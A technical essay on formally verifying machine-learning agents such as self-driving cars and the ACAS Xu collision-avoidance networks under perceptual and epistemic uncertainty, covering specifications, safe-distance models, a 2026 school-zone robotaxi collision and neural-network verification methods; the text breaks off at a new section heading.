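# Verifying machine-learning agents in open environments under perceptual and epistemic uncertainty

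## What has to be verified, and the two kinds of uncertainty

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. For a bridge or an ordinary computer program, engineers can usually write down what it consists of and what it will have to withstand. This is harder for agents built with machine learning. An agent here is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change what happens next, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot or a program that operates other programs. Many agents interpret their surroundings with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers from examples, so no engineer wrote a rule for what a pedestrian looks like. Such agents also tend to work in open environments, where nobody can list all the objects, actors and conditions at design time.

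Two kinds of uncertainty make these agents hard to verify. Perceptual uncertainty is doubt about the present state of the world that arises when sensors and perception software are noisy, wrong or blocked. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that comes from a lack of knowledge, here mostly on the part of the designers.

### The loop and a car that must brake

Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, split an agent that steers by camera into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the physical dynamics. Each of these is a map from inputs to outputs:

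- o = g(s, e). The sensor turns the true state s and the environment e into an observation o, such as an image.
- ŝ = h(o). Perception turns the observation into an estimate ŝ of the state.
- u = π(ŝ). The controller turns the estimate into an action u.
- s' = f(s, u). The physics turns the old state and the action into the next state s'.

Here e stands for everything in the environment that the designer does not control, such as the sun, the rain, the paint on the road and other people. Strictly, e belongs in f as well, since a wet road increases stopping distance. The next state feeds the next observation, so the four maps form a closed loop. The controller never has access to s and works from ŝ instead. A wrong ŝ produces a wrong action, which puts the car somewhere it should not be and so changes the next image. Because of this feedback, a network's accuracy on a set of test images does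 not by itself settle whether the car is safe. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, describes the same spread of uncertainty from state estimation through decisions to physical action.

Automatic emergency braking is a convenient example, which the 2020 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) also uses. A car travelling at v = 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and able to brake at a = 7.5 m/s², needs v²/2a = 225/15 = 15 m to stop. The controller starts braking once the perceived distance is 18 m or less, and keeps braking from then on. The camera delivers 20 frames a second, so the car covers 0.75 m between frames. The example ignores delays in the computer and the brakes.

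Suppose the network overestimates every distance by the same amount b. Braking starts at the first frame in which the true distance is at most 18 − b. One frame earlier the car was more than 18 − b away, so when the brakes come on it is more than 18 − b − 0.75 away. If b is at most 2.25 m, the car always stops in time. Between 2.25 m and 3 m, the outcome depends on the timing of the frames. Above 3 m, the car hits the obstacle every time.

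### Proof, statistics and tests

The argument about b is a small proof that covers every possible position of the frames at once, without anyone driving the car. In the general scheme that Seshia and colleagues describe, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the claim as E, M ⊨ P, which means that the system M satisfies the property P in environment E. The claim has to include the environment because the property is about both. For example, "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is about the car, which belongs to the system, and the pedestrian, who belongs to the environment.

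Testing gives weaker evidence. Suppose the over-reading is really 2.3 m, slightly more than the car can tolerate. The frame that triggers the brakes then falls somewhere between 14.95 m and 15.7 m from the obstacle, and if all positions are equally likely, the car fails to stop in time in one run out of fifteen. Ten test drives would all pass about half the time. A few thousand runs would give a good statistical estimate of the failure rate, with a margin of error, valid as long as the test runs resemble the real ones. An engineer who searched for the worst frame position would find a collision almost at once, but if such a search found nothing, that would not prove that a collision was impossible.

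*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three tasks in one notation. A disturbance x is what the environment does over time, a simulator turns x into a sequence of states, and the safety property is true or false of that sequence. Falsification looks for any x that breaks the property. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the most probable such x, and failure probability estimation estimates how often the property fails when x follows its modelled probabilities. Only falsification can be done without a probability model of the environment, which is an advantage when the probabilities are unknown. The survey reserves the term formal verification for a proof that the property holds under all disturbances. It also distinguishes verification (does the system meet its requirements?) from validation (does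 it serve its purpose where people will use it?). The two overlap in an open environment, because the requirements themselves refer to the surroundings.

Proof sounds like the obvious choice, then, but it has two drawbacks. It scales badly, because it has to account for every possible execution. And a proof is about a model. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the second difficulty into a formula:

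(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x the data and other material from the design stage, and Ĝ the guarantee about them. On the right, w is the real system, e its real surroundings, and G the guarantee people want. The letter u stands for the combination of model and reality (not the control action in the loop above), and A is the assumption that connects the two. If A fails, the theorem is still true, but it no longer applies to the car. In the braking proof, A includes a dry road, an obstacle that stands still, a camera that never drops a frame and an over-reading that stays constant. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the car needs 22.5 m to stop and would crash even with a perfect camera.

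Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. The assumptions were vaguest about the parts of the loop that engineers understand least. The papers often underspecified their assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated any about neural networks. The sample was hand-picked, so the exact counts are weak evidence.

When the network is verified alone, even the meaning of "for all" is unclear. A proof about a program covers all its inputs, but Wing points out that a learned model is only meant to work on the kind of data the real world produces, so a proof need not cover every conceivable distribution. She proposes writing D, M ⊨ P, which states the data D explicitly, including unseen data, alongside the model M and the property P. Someone still has to describe the unseen data, and the description may well repeat the assumptions used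 to build the model. Wing sensibly suggests checking the description of D separately with statistical tools, or starting from one small enough to inspect by hand, but this does not completely remove the circularity.

### Where the uncertainty sits

Perceptual uncertainty is the gap between s and ŝ. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) defines it as limited knowledge of the true state of the world, which can be expressed as probabilities over the possible states. For example, a pedestrian is probably standing still but may be about to walk. The paper lists seven sources of this uncertainty. Two belong to g: how much the scene reveals, given distance, light and obstructions, and what the sensor can pick up. The other five mostly concern h and how it was built: a vague definition of "pedestrian", situations missing from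 the training data, labellers who disagree, doubt about what the network has learned, and doubt about whether the conditions of use match those of training.

The terms aleatoric and epistemic instead classify uncertainty by whether more knowledge would reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces aleatoric to the Latin *alea*, for the rolling of dice, and epistemic to the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when the probabilities are known, such as random pixel noise in g or gusts of wind in f. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. It is present in f when engineers know the friction of the tyres only roughly, in h when nobody has tried the network on a certain kind of image, and in e when nobody knows what the environment may contain. The controller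 π in the braking example has neither kind, since a person wrote the 18 m rule and can read it.

Perceptual uncertainty can be of either kind, and most real cases are a mixture. Suppose a parked van hides a child. The street produces the same image with or without the child, so no h can tell the two cases apart. This uncertainty arises in g, so a second camera or a slower approach would reduce it, but more training would not. The designers also do not know at first how often children stand behind parked vans, and that uncertainty is epistemic. Once they have good figures, the remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

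An unfamiliar object, such as an overturned trailer, is the opposite case. The image contains plenty of information, but h may output nonsense because the training data held nothing similar. Training on images of overturned trailers would help.

Glare from a low sun is rare but well known. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts the causes of perception failures by whether they lie in the agent, the environment or the target. Glare involves all three, because sunlight shines into the camera, the image saturates, and the car ahead disappears from it. Designers can largely predict when glare will occur by looking up when the sun is low. But they have to measure how far the network misreads a distance in glare, and with few glare images the measurement will be poor. If glare hides the obstacle for three frames just when braking should begin, the car loses 3 × 0.75 = 2.25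 m, which is the whole margin.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. A coin toss is the textbook example of chance, yet someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance. Khan and colleagues similarly class variation in weather and traffic as aleatoric when it is natural variability, and as epistemic when engineers have modelled it badly or tested it too little. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way split contains contradictions and needs replacing. I think the split is still useful for verification, but it is easy to misuse, commonly by assuming that more data always shrinks the epistemic part.

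*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this assumption is false. Its construction has two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. In region 1, the label equals a hidden bit J, which has no influence on region 0. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information between J and the label to be predicted, stays at log 2 (one bit) however much data arrives from region 0, but a single observation from region 1 reduces it to zero. Similarly, a million kilometres of daytime driving could leave us no less uncertain about how the car's network reads distances at night.

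That is an extreme case, and day and night images do have something in common. But Young also shows that when a small share η of the data comes from the other region, n samples provide almost no information about that region unless η is at least about 1/n. If a condition appears in one frame in a million, it takes roughly a million frames before the data start to be informative about it. The amount of data behind a safety claim therefore means little unless we also know where the data came from. Engineers often train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge, but Young proves that under some kinds of training the disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same.

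### What makes an environment open

Formal verification had its early successes with systems such as device drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to hardware. The environment can affect a driver only through a well-defined interface. Seshia and colleagues note that for a car in city traffic, it may be impossible even to name all the environment's variables, and nobody knows in advance how many other road users there will be. In the notation above, e has no fixed list of components.

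A mathematical model can capture part of this. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) describes an environment by a set of parameters that apply everywhere and a collection of elements that the system may observe only from certain places. The collection can have any length, so the number of variables is not fixed beforehand. This allows for an unknown number of pedestrians, but not for a kind of object that nobody thought to include.

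The traditional remedy is to over-approximate by letting the modelled environment do more than the real one can. The analysis is then sound, meaning that it never declares the modelled system safe when that model can fail. But if the model lets an obstacle appear out of nowhere 14 m ahead, no controller can pass, because the car needs 15 m to stop. Seshia and colleagues warn that for agents like these, such models produce so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless. Someone therefore has to assume that no obstacle will appear at 14 m, and that assumption may be false.

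Something new in the environment is dangerous only if it breaks an assumption that the agent's behaviour, or the proof about it, relies on. A lorry painted an unfamiliar colour is harmless if the network still estimates its distance correctly. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which studies software agents that work through a computer's command line, treats novelty as relative to the agent and its task, so a change may break one strategy and make no difference to another.

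Openness also comes in degrees. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, defines it by how controlled the environment is, and observes that most deployed autonomous systems work under substantial constraints. The solar farm robot it discusses, for example, works behind a fence. Engineers record such limits in an operational design domain, which states the conditions in which a system is meant to work. These limits reduce the problem but do not remove it, since a fence does not stop hail or a fox. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) holds that developers of automated cars can mitigate the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminate it, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), moving into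 open environments shifts development from providing guarantees about known conditions towards noticing and handling unknown ones.

### The problem as researchers put it in 2016 and 2026

In the first version of their white paper, from July 2016, Seshia and colleagues named five challenges: modelling the environment, specifying what the system should do, modelling systems that learn, generating training data, and making the verification software scale. In the 2020 revision, they combined the last two and added correct-by-construction design, which means building the system to meet its specification from the start instead of checking it afterwards. They illustrated the scale of the problem with a colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels, which can take 256 to the power of 1,800,000 different values, and with the networks in the braking example, which had up to 60 million parameters. Even with every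 challenge solved, they expected that nobody would be able to prove unconditional safety and that systems would need protection at run time.

A decade later, the diagnosis is similar. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda based on discussions at the AI conference AAAI 2026. Embodied AI means agents with a physical body, such as robots and cars. The agenda names four sources of trouble: imperfect perception, unpredictable people, open-world conditions that make learned components fail, and emergent behaviour, meaning failures that arise from how modules interact even when each module does its own job. Human behaviour was already part of environment modelling in 2016. Emergent behaviour now has its own heading, and the braking car shows why. A distance error of 2.5 m may be acceptable for a perception network, and an 18 m threshold is reasonable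 for a controller that receives accurate distances, but together they can cause a crash.

Zheng and colleagues consider end-to-end verification of such agents computationally intractable, partly because there is little suitable to reason about. "Do not harm humans" is too vague to formalise, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. They propose combining tests on meaningful scenarios, proofs that handle one module at a time, and checks during operation, using the results of each to inform the others throughout the system's life. Their research agenda reports no experiment showing that the combination works. Farrell and colleagues also want to combine methods, but they note that nobody has settled how much confidence each kind of result deserves, how to combine the results into one argument, or even whether two techniques applied to the same subsystem are verifying the same property.

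## Stating the requirement and the conditions it covers

To tell whether two techniques have verified the same property, engineers first need to write that property down. A specification states required or forbidden behaviour precisely enough that every recording of a drive either satisfies or violates it. Ordinary English is rarely this precise, so engineers often use temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to the usual "and", "or" and "if".

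### From a sentence to a formula

Take the rule "whenever a pedestrian is in the road, speed reaches 0 within 5 seconds". In temporal logic it becomes:

G (p → F[0,5] (v = 0))

- p is true at every moment when a pedestrian is in the road, and v is the car's speed.
- F[0,5], from "finally", means "at some moment between now and 5 seconds from now".
- The arrow means "if ... then". At moments when p is false, the part in brackets holds automatically.
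- G, from "globally", means that the part in brackets holds at every moment of the drive.

A program can check this formula against a recording. Writing the rule out also makes its flaws easier to see. The car from the braking example takes 2 seconds to stop from 15 m/s, so it may carry on for 3 seconds (45 m), brake over the next 15 m, and still satisfy the rule despite running over a pedestrian who stood 30 m ahead. The rule also requires the car to stop for a pedestrian a kilometre away. Because the speed only has to reach 0 for an instant, the car may creep towards someone lying in the road as long as it pauses every five seconds.

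A better attempt is G (d > 0 ∨ v = 0), where d is the distance to the nearest person and ∨ means "or". It requires that the car never touch anyone while moving. It allows contact when v = 0 because people can walk into a stationary car.

Formulas can also yield numbers instead of a pass or fail. Seshia and colleagues recommend this partly because machine-learning goals are expressed as costs or rewards. For "d is always above 0", the natural choice is the smallest d during the run. With perfect perception, the braking car ends up between 2.25 m and 3 m from the obstacle. If it overestimates distances by 2 m, it still passes, but ends up only 0.25 m to 1 m away.

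Other requirements are about probability. Mitra and colleagues use the example of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. With w for the permitted sideways distance from the centre line, their formula is:

P=? [F (|cte| > w)]

Here cte is the cross-track error, the aircraft's actual distance from the centre line, and the vertical bars mean that errors to the left and right count the same. F has no time limit this time, so the square brackets describe runs in which the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. P=? is a query for the probability of such a run. An engineer turns the query into a requirement by replacing "=?" with a limit such as "≤ 0.0001". Whether the aircraft meets that limit can depend heavily on the length of the run. A one-in-a-million chance of leaving the taxiway in any given second comes to about 0.36% over an hour, and to near certainty if the aircraft taxis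 for long enough.

### "In the road" and "seen in the road"

In the pedestrian rule, p describes the true state of the world, but the controller has only the perceived state. Let q mean "the network reports a pedestrian in the road". Replacing p with q gives a rule that the car's computer can check while driving, and that engineers may be able to prove, because it concerns only the controller and the brakes. But if the network never reports a pedestrian, the car satisfies this rule even when it hits one.

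The true state therefore has to stay in the requirement, and something has to connect it to the perceived one. One way is to split the five seconds:

- G (p → F[0,1] q): the network reports every pedestrian within 1 second.
- G (q → F[0,4] (v = 0)): the car stops within 4 seconds of a report.

Together these imply the original rule. The line about stopping is ordinary engineering. Most of the difficulty is in the line about reporting, because checking it requires knowing p independently of the network. This is easy in a simulator, since the program placed the pedestrians. Mitra and colleagues add that engineers can get the true state in controlled experiments with extra instruments, at a higher cost.

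Verifying the network separately against a complete specification would require defining "pedestrian" as a set of images, in terms of pixel colours. The definition would have to include a person in a wheelchair, a person under an umbrella and half a person behind a van, and exclude a life-sized poster of a footballer. Nobody knows how to write such a definition, which is why engineers train a network instead. In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) contrasts learned systems of this kind with ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which a mathematical specification exists. He also mentions an intermediate option, using a simulator as the formal specification.

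Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole system and leaving the network out of the requirement, for example "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving". The network's developers still need a target, but they can often derive one by working backwards from the system requirement. In the braking example, the limit of 2.25 m on the over-reading came from the requirement not to hit the obstacle, the strength of the brakes and the 18 m rule, without anyone having to define an obstacle in pixels.

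### The operational design domain

No car can meet its requirement on every road and in all weather, so the requirement applies only inside the car's operational design domain. Engineers typically write the domain as a list of attributes with permitted values, such as streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, daylight, and no ice. Terrier calls the domain a key to formalising the specification of AI-based systems.

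Two simple ways of limiting the requirement to the domain both have flaws. Let "odd" be true whenever all the listed conditions hold. Under (G odd) → (G safe), a single patch of ice means that the formula requires nothing of the car for the whole drive. G (odd → safe) lifts the requirement only while the car is on the ice. But if the car slides across the ice and hits something on the dry road just beyond, it has violated the requirement, even though it could no longer prevent the collision. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, single out such changes in conditions during hard braking as especially challenging.

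It is also hard to tell from the list how many situations it covers. Twelve attributes with four values each fit on one page but allow 4¹², or almost 17 million, combinations. Engineers may have tested wet roads and low sun separately but never low sun reflected off a wet road. New kinds of objects are a worse problem because they can appear without violating any listed condition. A car that meets an overturned trailer on a dry street in daylight is still formally inside its domain, even if the network's training data contained nothing similar.

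Mitra and colleagues describe a way to find the domain instead of fixing it beforehand. Engineers start with a large set of conditions and shrink it until they can prove the system safe with the perception errors that occur in the remaining conditions. Either way, the car has to detect during the drive when it has left its domain.

### A safe distance, and what it assumes about other people

Even inside its domain, a car cannot always avoid being hit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a motorway surrounded by other cars, where no action rules out a crash. The researchers, from the driving-technology company Mobileye, therefore require that the car never cause an accident and that it make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal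 duty of care into formulas.

The simplest one covers a car following another. The minimum safe gap is:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·a_min) − v_f² / (2·a_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is 0. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a_acc in that time, and then brakes at a_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than a_max.

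Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², a_min = 7.5 m/s² and a_max = 10 m/s². The rear car covers 7.5 m during its response time, plus 0.25 m because in the worst case it accelerates. It is then moving at 16 m/s and needs another 17.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 11.25 m. The safe gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 17.1 − 11.25 = 13.6 m. If the front car is already stationary, nothing is subtracted and the gap rises to 24.8 m. That gap is larger than the 18 m threshold in the braking example, which ignored delays.

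The proof is by induction. As long as the gap is at least d_min, the rear car may drive freely. Once the gap falls below d_min, the rear car has ρ seconds to start braking, and it must brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that the cars do not collide during any such episode, and the next episode can begin only from a safe gap.

In work that Intel funded to help validate and improve RSS, Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can miss some collisions. It compares only the places where the two cars stop, but if the rear car has much better brakes, they can collide earlier, while both are still moving. With the values above, but with a rear car that brakes at 10 m/s² and a front car that brakes at 5 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of 0. In the calculation, the rear car then overlaps the front one by 2.1 m before stopping almost 2 m behind it.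 The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, so the theorem is true but does not cover this pair. Koopman and colleagues added a formula that does. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

Choosing the numbers is a harder problem. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with various braking abilities. The gaps ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m, with the longest for a car on ice following one with excellent grip. A car that always allowed for the worst case would keep 727 m away even on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the domain into small pieces, such as "flat dry road" and "icy hill", each with its own limits and proof. This is an improvement because a proof no longer has to cover ice and dry road with one number. The car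 could still pick the wrong piece, though, and if it mistakes black ice for a wet road, the proof it relies on won't cover the actual conditions.

RSS also assumes that perception is accurate. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) criticizes the assumption that the system detects all road users perfectly, and adds monitoring for malfunctions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing errors separately by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. In the terms used earlier, the following-distance rule is a rule about q, and the step from p to q needs separate evidence.

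The value of a_max is an assumption about other people's behaviour. A 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE lists the minimum set of such assumptions for automated vehicles. According to *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023), behaviour counts as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That definition sets no threshold for the rate, so it is unclear whether it covers very rare events, such as a lorry hitting a fallen boulder and stopping faster than any brakes allow. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends the parameters as a way for a society to balance safety and usefulness, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose them. That seems right, but the strength of the guarantee then depends partly on a policy decision that can't be settled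 by proof.

### People nobody can see

The choice is most uncomfortable on a street lined with parked cars. If a child could step out 3 m ahead at any moment, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7.5 m/s² can stop in time only from 3.9 m/s (14 km/h) or less. If the child could appear 1 m ahead, the car has to crawl. Koopman and colleagues write that assuming every parked car hides such a child would cause permanent gridlock.

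RSS defines an exposure time, the first moment when nothing blocks the view of a person or vehicle. The normal rules apply from then on, but before that the car must allow for hidden road users, except those behaving unreasonably, for instance by moving faster than a set limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this to a pedestrian behind a parked car and conclude that the driver may assume the pedestrian will not run out. They argue that driving would be impossible without such assumptions, because a car could never leave a side road if it had to allow for a vehicle coming at any speed from behind the building on the corner.

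This argument shows that some limit is necessary, but not that the limit should be the same everywhere. Children run out from behind cars, probably at a "measurable rate" near a school in the morning. Koopman and colleagues would let the expected risk depend on the context. It would be low in the middle of the night, higher with children nearby, and very high after a ball has rolled into the street, when the car should drive very slowly. They left the mathematics of transitions between these risk levels to future work.

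A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 raised this issue. A driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school at about 8:30 in the morning. The child reported minor injuries. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days later. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) states that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

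Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA, however, is asking whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children around. Waymo's comparison covers what happened after the exposure time, but NHTSA's question includes the car's speed on arrival, and an attentive human might have been going more slowly.

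By a rough estimate, a car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before the place of impact. Under steady braking, the distance depends on the difference between the squares of the initial and final speeds. Here that difference is 17² − 6² = 253, so a car approaching at less than about 15.9 mph, the square root of 253, would have stopped in time. The estimate is rough because Waymo's figures are rounded. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, puts the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph zone. The car was well within the limit, so it would have met a specification that consisted only of "obey the posted limit".

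The NTSB instead describes the SUV as standing in a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign, and says the child got out of the last vehicle and crossed in front of it. A rule requiring the car to slow down beside parked or double-parked vehicles might not have applied to a queue of traffic.

The operational design domain did not help either. In its crash report, reposted in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Waymo marked the car as inside its domain. NHTSA asked the company to state that domain for each area and to explain how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, so outsiders cannot tell what the car was supposed to assume about children it could not see.

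### Rules that conflict, and specifications drafted by machine

Each of these rules may be sensible alone and still conflict with another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to avoid this. The car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each other vehicle and obeys the strictest, which satisfies them all. They note that this could easily fail if the model also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, because the car could then have to accelerate and brake at once.

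Many traffic rules lack this convenient form, including the duty to stop for school buses. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over that duty in November 2026. Rules can also conflict. On a narrow road, a car that must leave 1.5 m when passing a cyclist and must never cross a solid centre line can obey both rules by staying behind the cyclist. If it must also make progress, it cannot obey all three. Designers can rank the rules, but then they have to justify the ranking.

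Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous than contradictory requirements, which people will notice because every design fails them. An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is impossible, so if the domain accidentally specifies both heavy rain and a dry road, a verifier will pass any car.

Writing requirements and assumptions by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it. In specification mining, a program infers likely rules from recorded behaviour or other material. Seshia and colleagues suggest using it for the interface of a learned component, where an approximate specification is good enough for testing. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* similarly derives assumed values for the behaviour of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers from recorded traffic in four common scenarios. Recordings only cover what people did at the time,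 so a driver could brake harder than anyone in the data.

Language models could start from written requirements instead. Zheng and colleagues consider the models promising for turning such requirements into structured test scenarios, but warn that they hallucinate, produce inconsistent output and are sensitive to small changes in the prompt. They propose constraining the models' output with traffic rules, physical laws and structured descriptions of the scene, but give no figures on how well this works. Such constraints should catch a scenario in which a pedestrian walks through a wall, but they are less likely to catch a formula that is consistent and means the wrong thing. If a model drafted the pedestrian rule as G (p → F[0,5] G (v = 0)), with one extra G, the car would have to stop for the first pedestrian it met and never move again. A reviewer could easily miss the extra letter when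 reading the formula, but would notice the mistake at once after running it on a recording of an ordinary drive.

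## Proving properties of the neural network alone

A network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, and tries to prove that every input in the set gives an allowed output. Training has already fixed the network's weights, so the network is a very long formula. For the braking car, the inputs might be all images close to a given photograph, and the allowed outputs all distances between 17 m and 19 m. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input whose output is not allowed) or, if it runs out of time, no answer.

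### Bounds and case splits

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output y:

- z₁ = ReLU(x)
- z₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- y = z₁ − z₂

The output y is 0 when x is negative, equals x when x is between 0 and 0.5, and stays at 0.5 for larger x. The network therefore satisfies a requirement that y never exceed 0.6, but a verifier has to establish this layer by layer.

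The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the bounds on its inputs. Since x lies between −1 and 1, z₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, z₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on y is the highest z₁ minus the lowest z₂, which is 1, so the proof fails. The bound is loose because it combines z₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with z₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. The method does not track that both neurons depend on the same x, and in a deep network this makes the bounds looser from layer to layer.

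Linear relaxation keeps x in the bounds. If the input c of a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output is at most u(c − l)/(u − l), the straight line between the two ends of its graph. It is also at least αc, for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, z₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and z₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5), so:

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 1, it can reach 1.5. With α = 0.5, x cancels out and the bound is 0.75 everywhere. This is the lowest bound any slope gives, but it is still above 0.6.

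Branch and bound tightens the bound further by splitting the problem into cases. A neuron is undecided if its input could be positive or negative. The verifier picks an undecided neuron, here z₁, and bounds the output separately for each sign of that neuron's input. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, so y = 0. Otherwise z₁ is exactly x, and with α = 1 the bound becomes y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both cases stay below 0.6, which completes the proof even though z₂ is still undecided in the second case. A verifier can also split the range of an input, which works well when there are only a few inputs. For images, which have thousands of inputs, splitting neurons is usually better.

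Each split can double the number of cases, so n undecided neurons can lead to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) surveys other approaches, such as encoding the whole network for a general-purpose optimiser, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. These approaches face the same exponential growth. In practice, verifiers succeed when most neurons are decided from the start or when the bounds are tight enough to settle a case early.

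### ACAS Xu

The standard test for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is near. Terrier contrasted ACAS Xu with camera networks because it has a mathematical specification. The original design stored its advice in a huge table, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small networks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs stand for "clear of conflict" and weak and strong turns to the left and right.

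Because all five inputs are physical quantities, engineers can write properties about them directly. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the prototype always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never does so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had only handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Checking every combination of active and inactive states for 300 ReLUs could have taken 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases only when the search requires it.

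The benchmark now consists of 186 queries. When researchers first ran them, some took days and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have since settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property holds in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47.

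However, none of these properties rules out a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested directly whether one could occur. They assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and worked backwards from near collisions to the positions that could lead to them. The search usually took less than a minute to find a failure. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back. By comparison, 1.5 million random simulations at equal altitude found about 17 failures on average. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft to speeds of at least 1,000 feet per second, they proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe.

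The 2017 proofs are still correct, but each covers only one output at a time. A collision depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft moves between them.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

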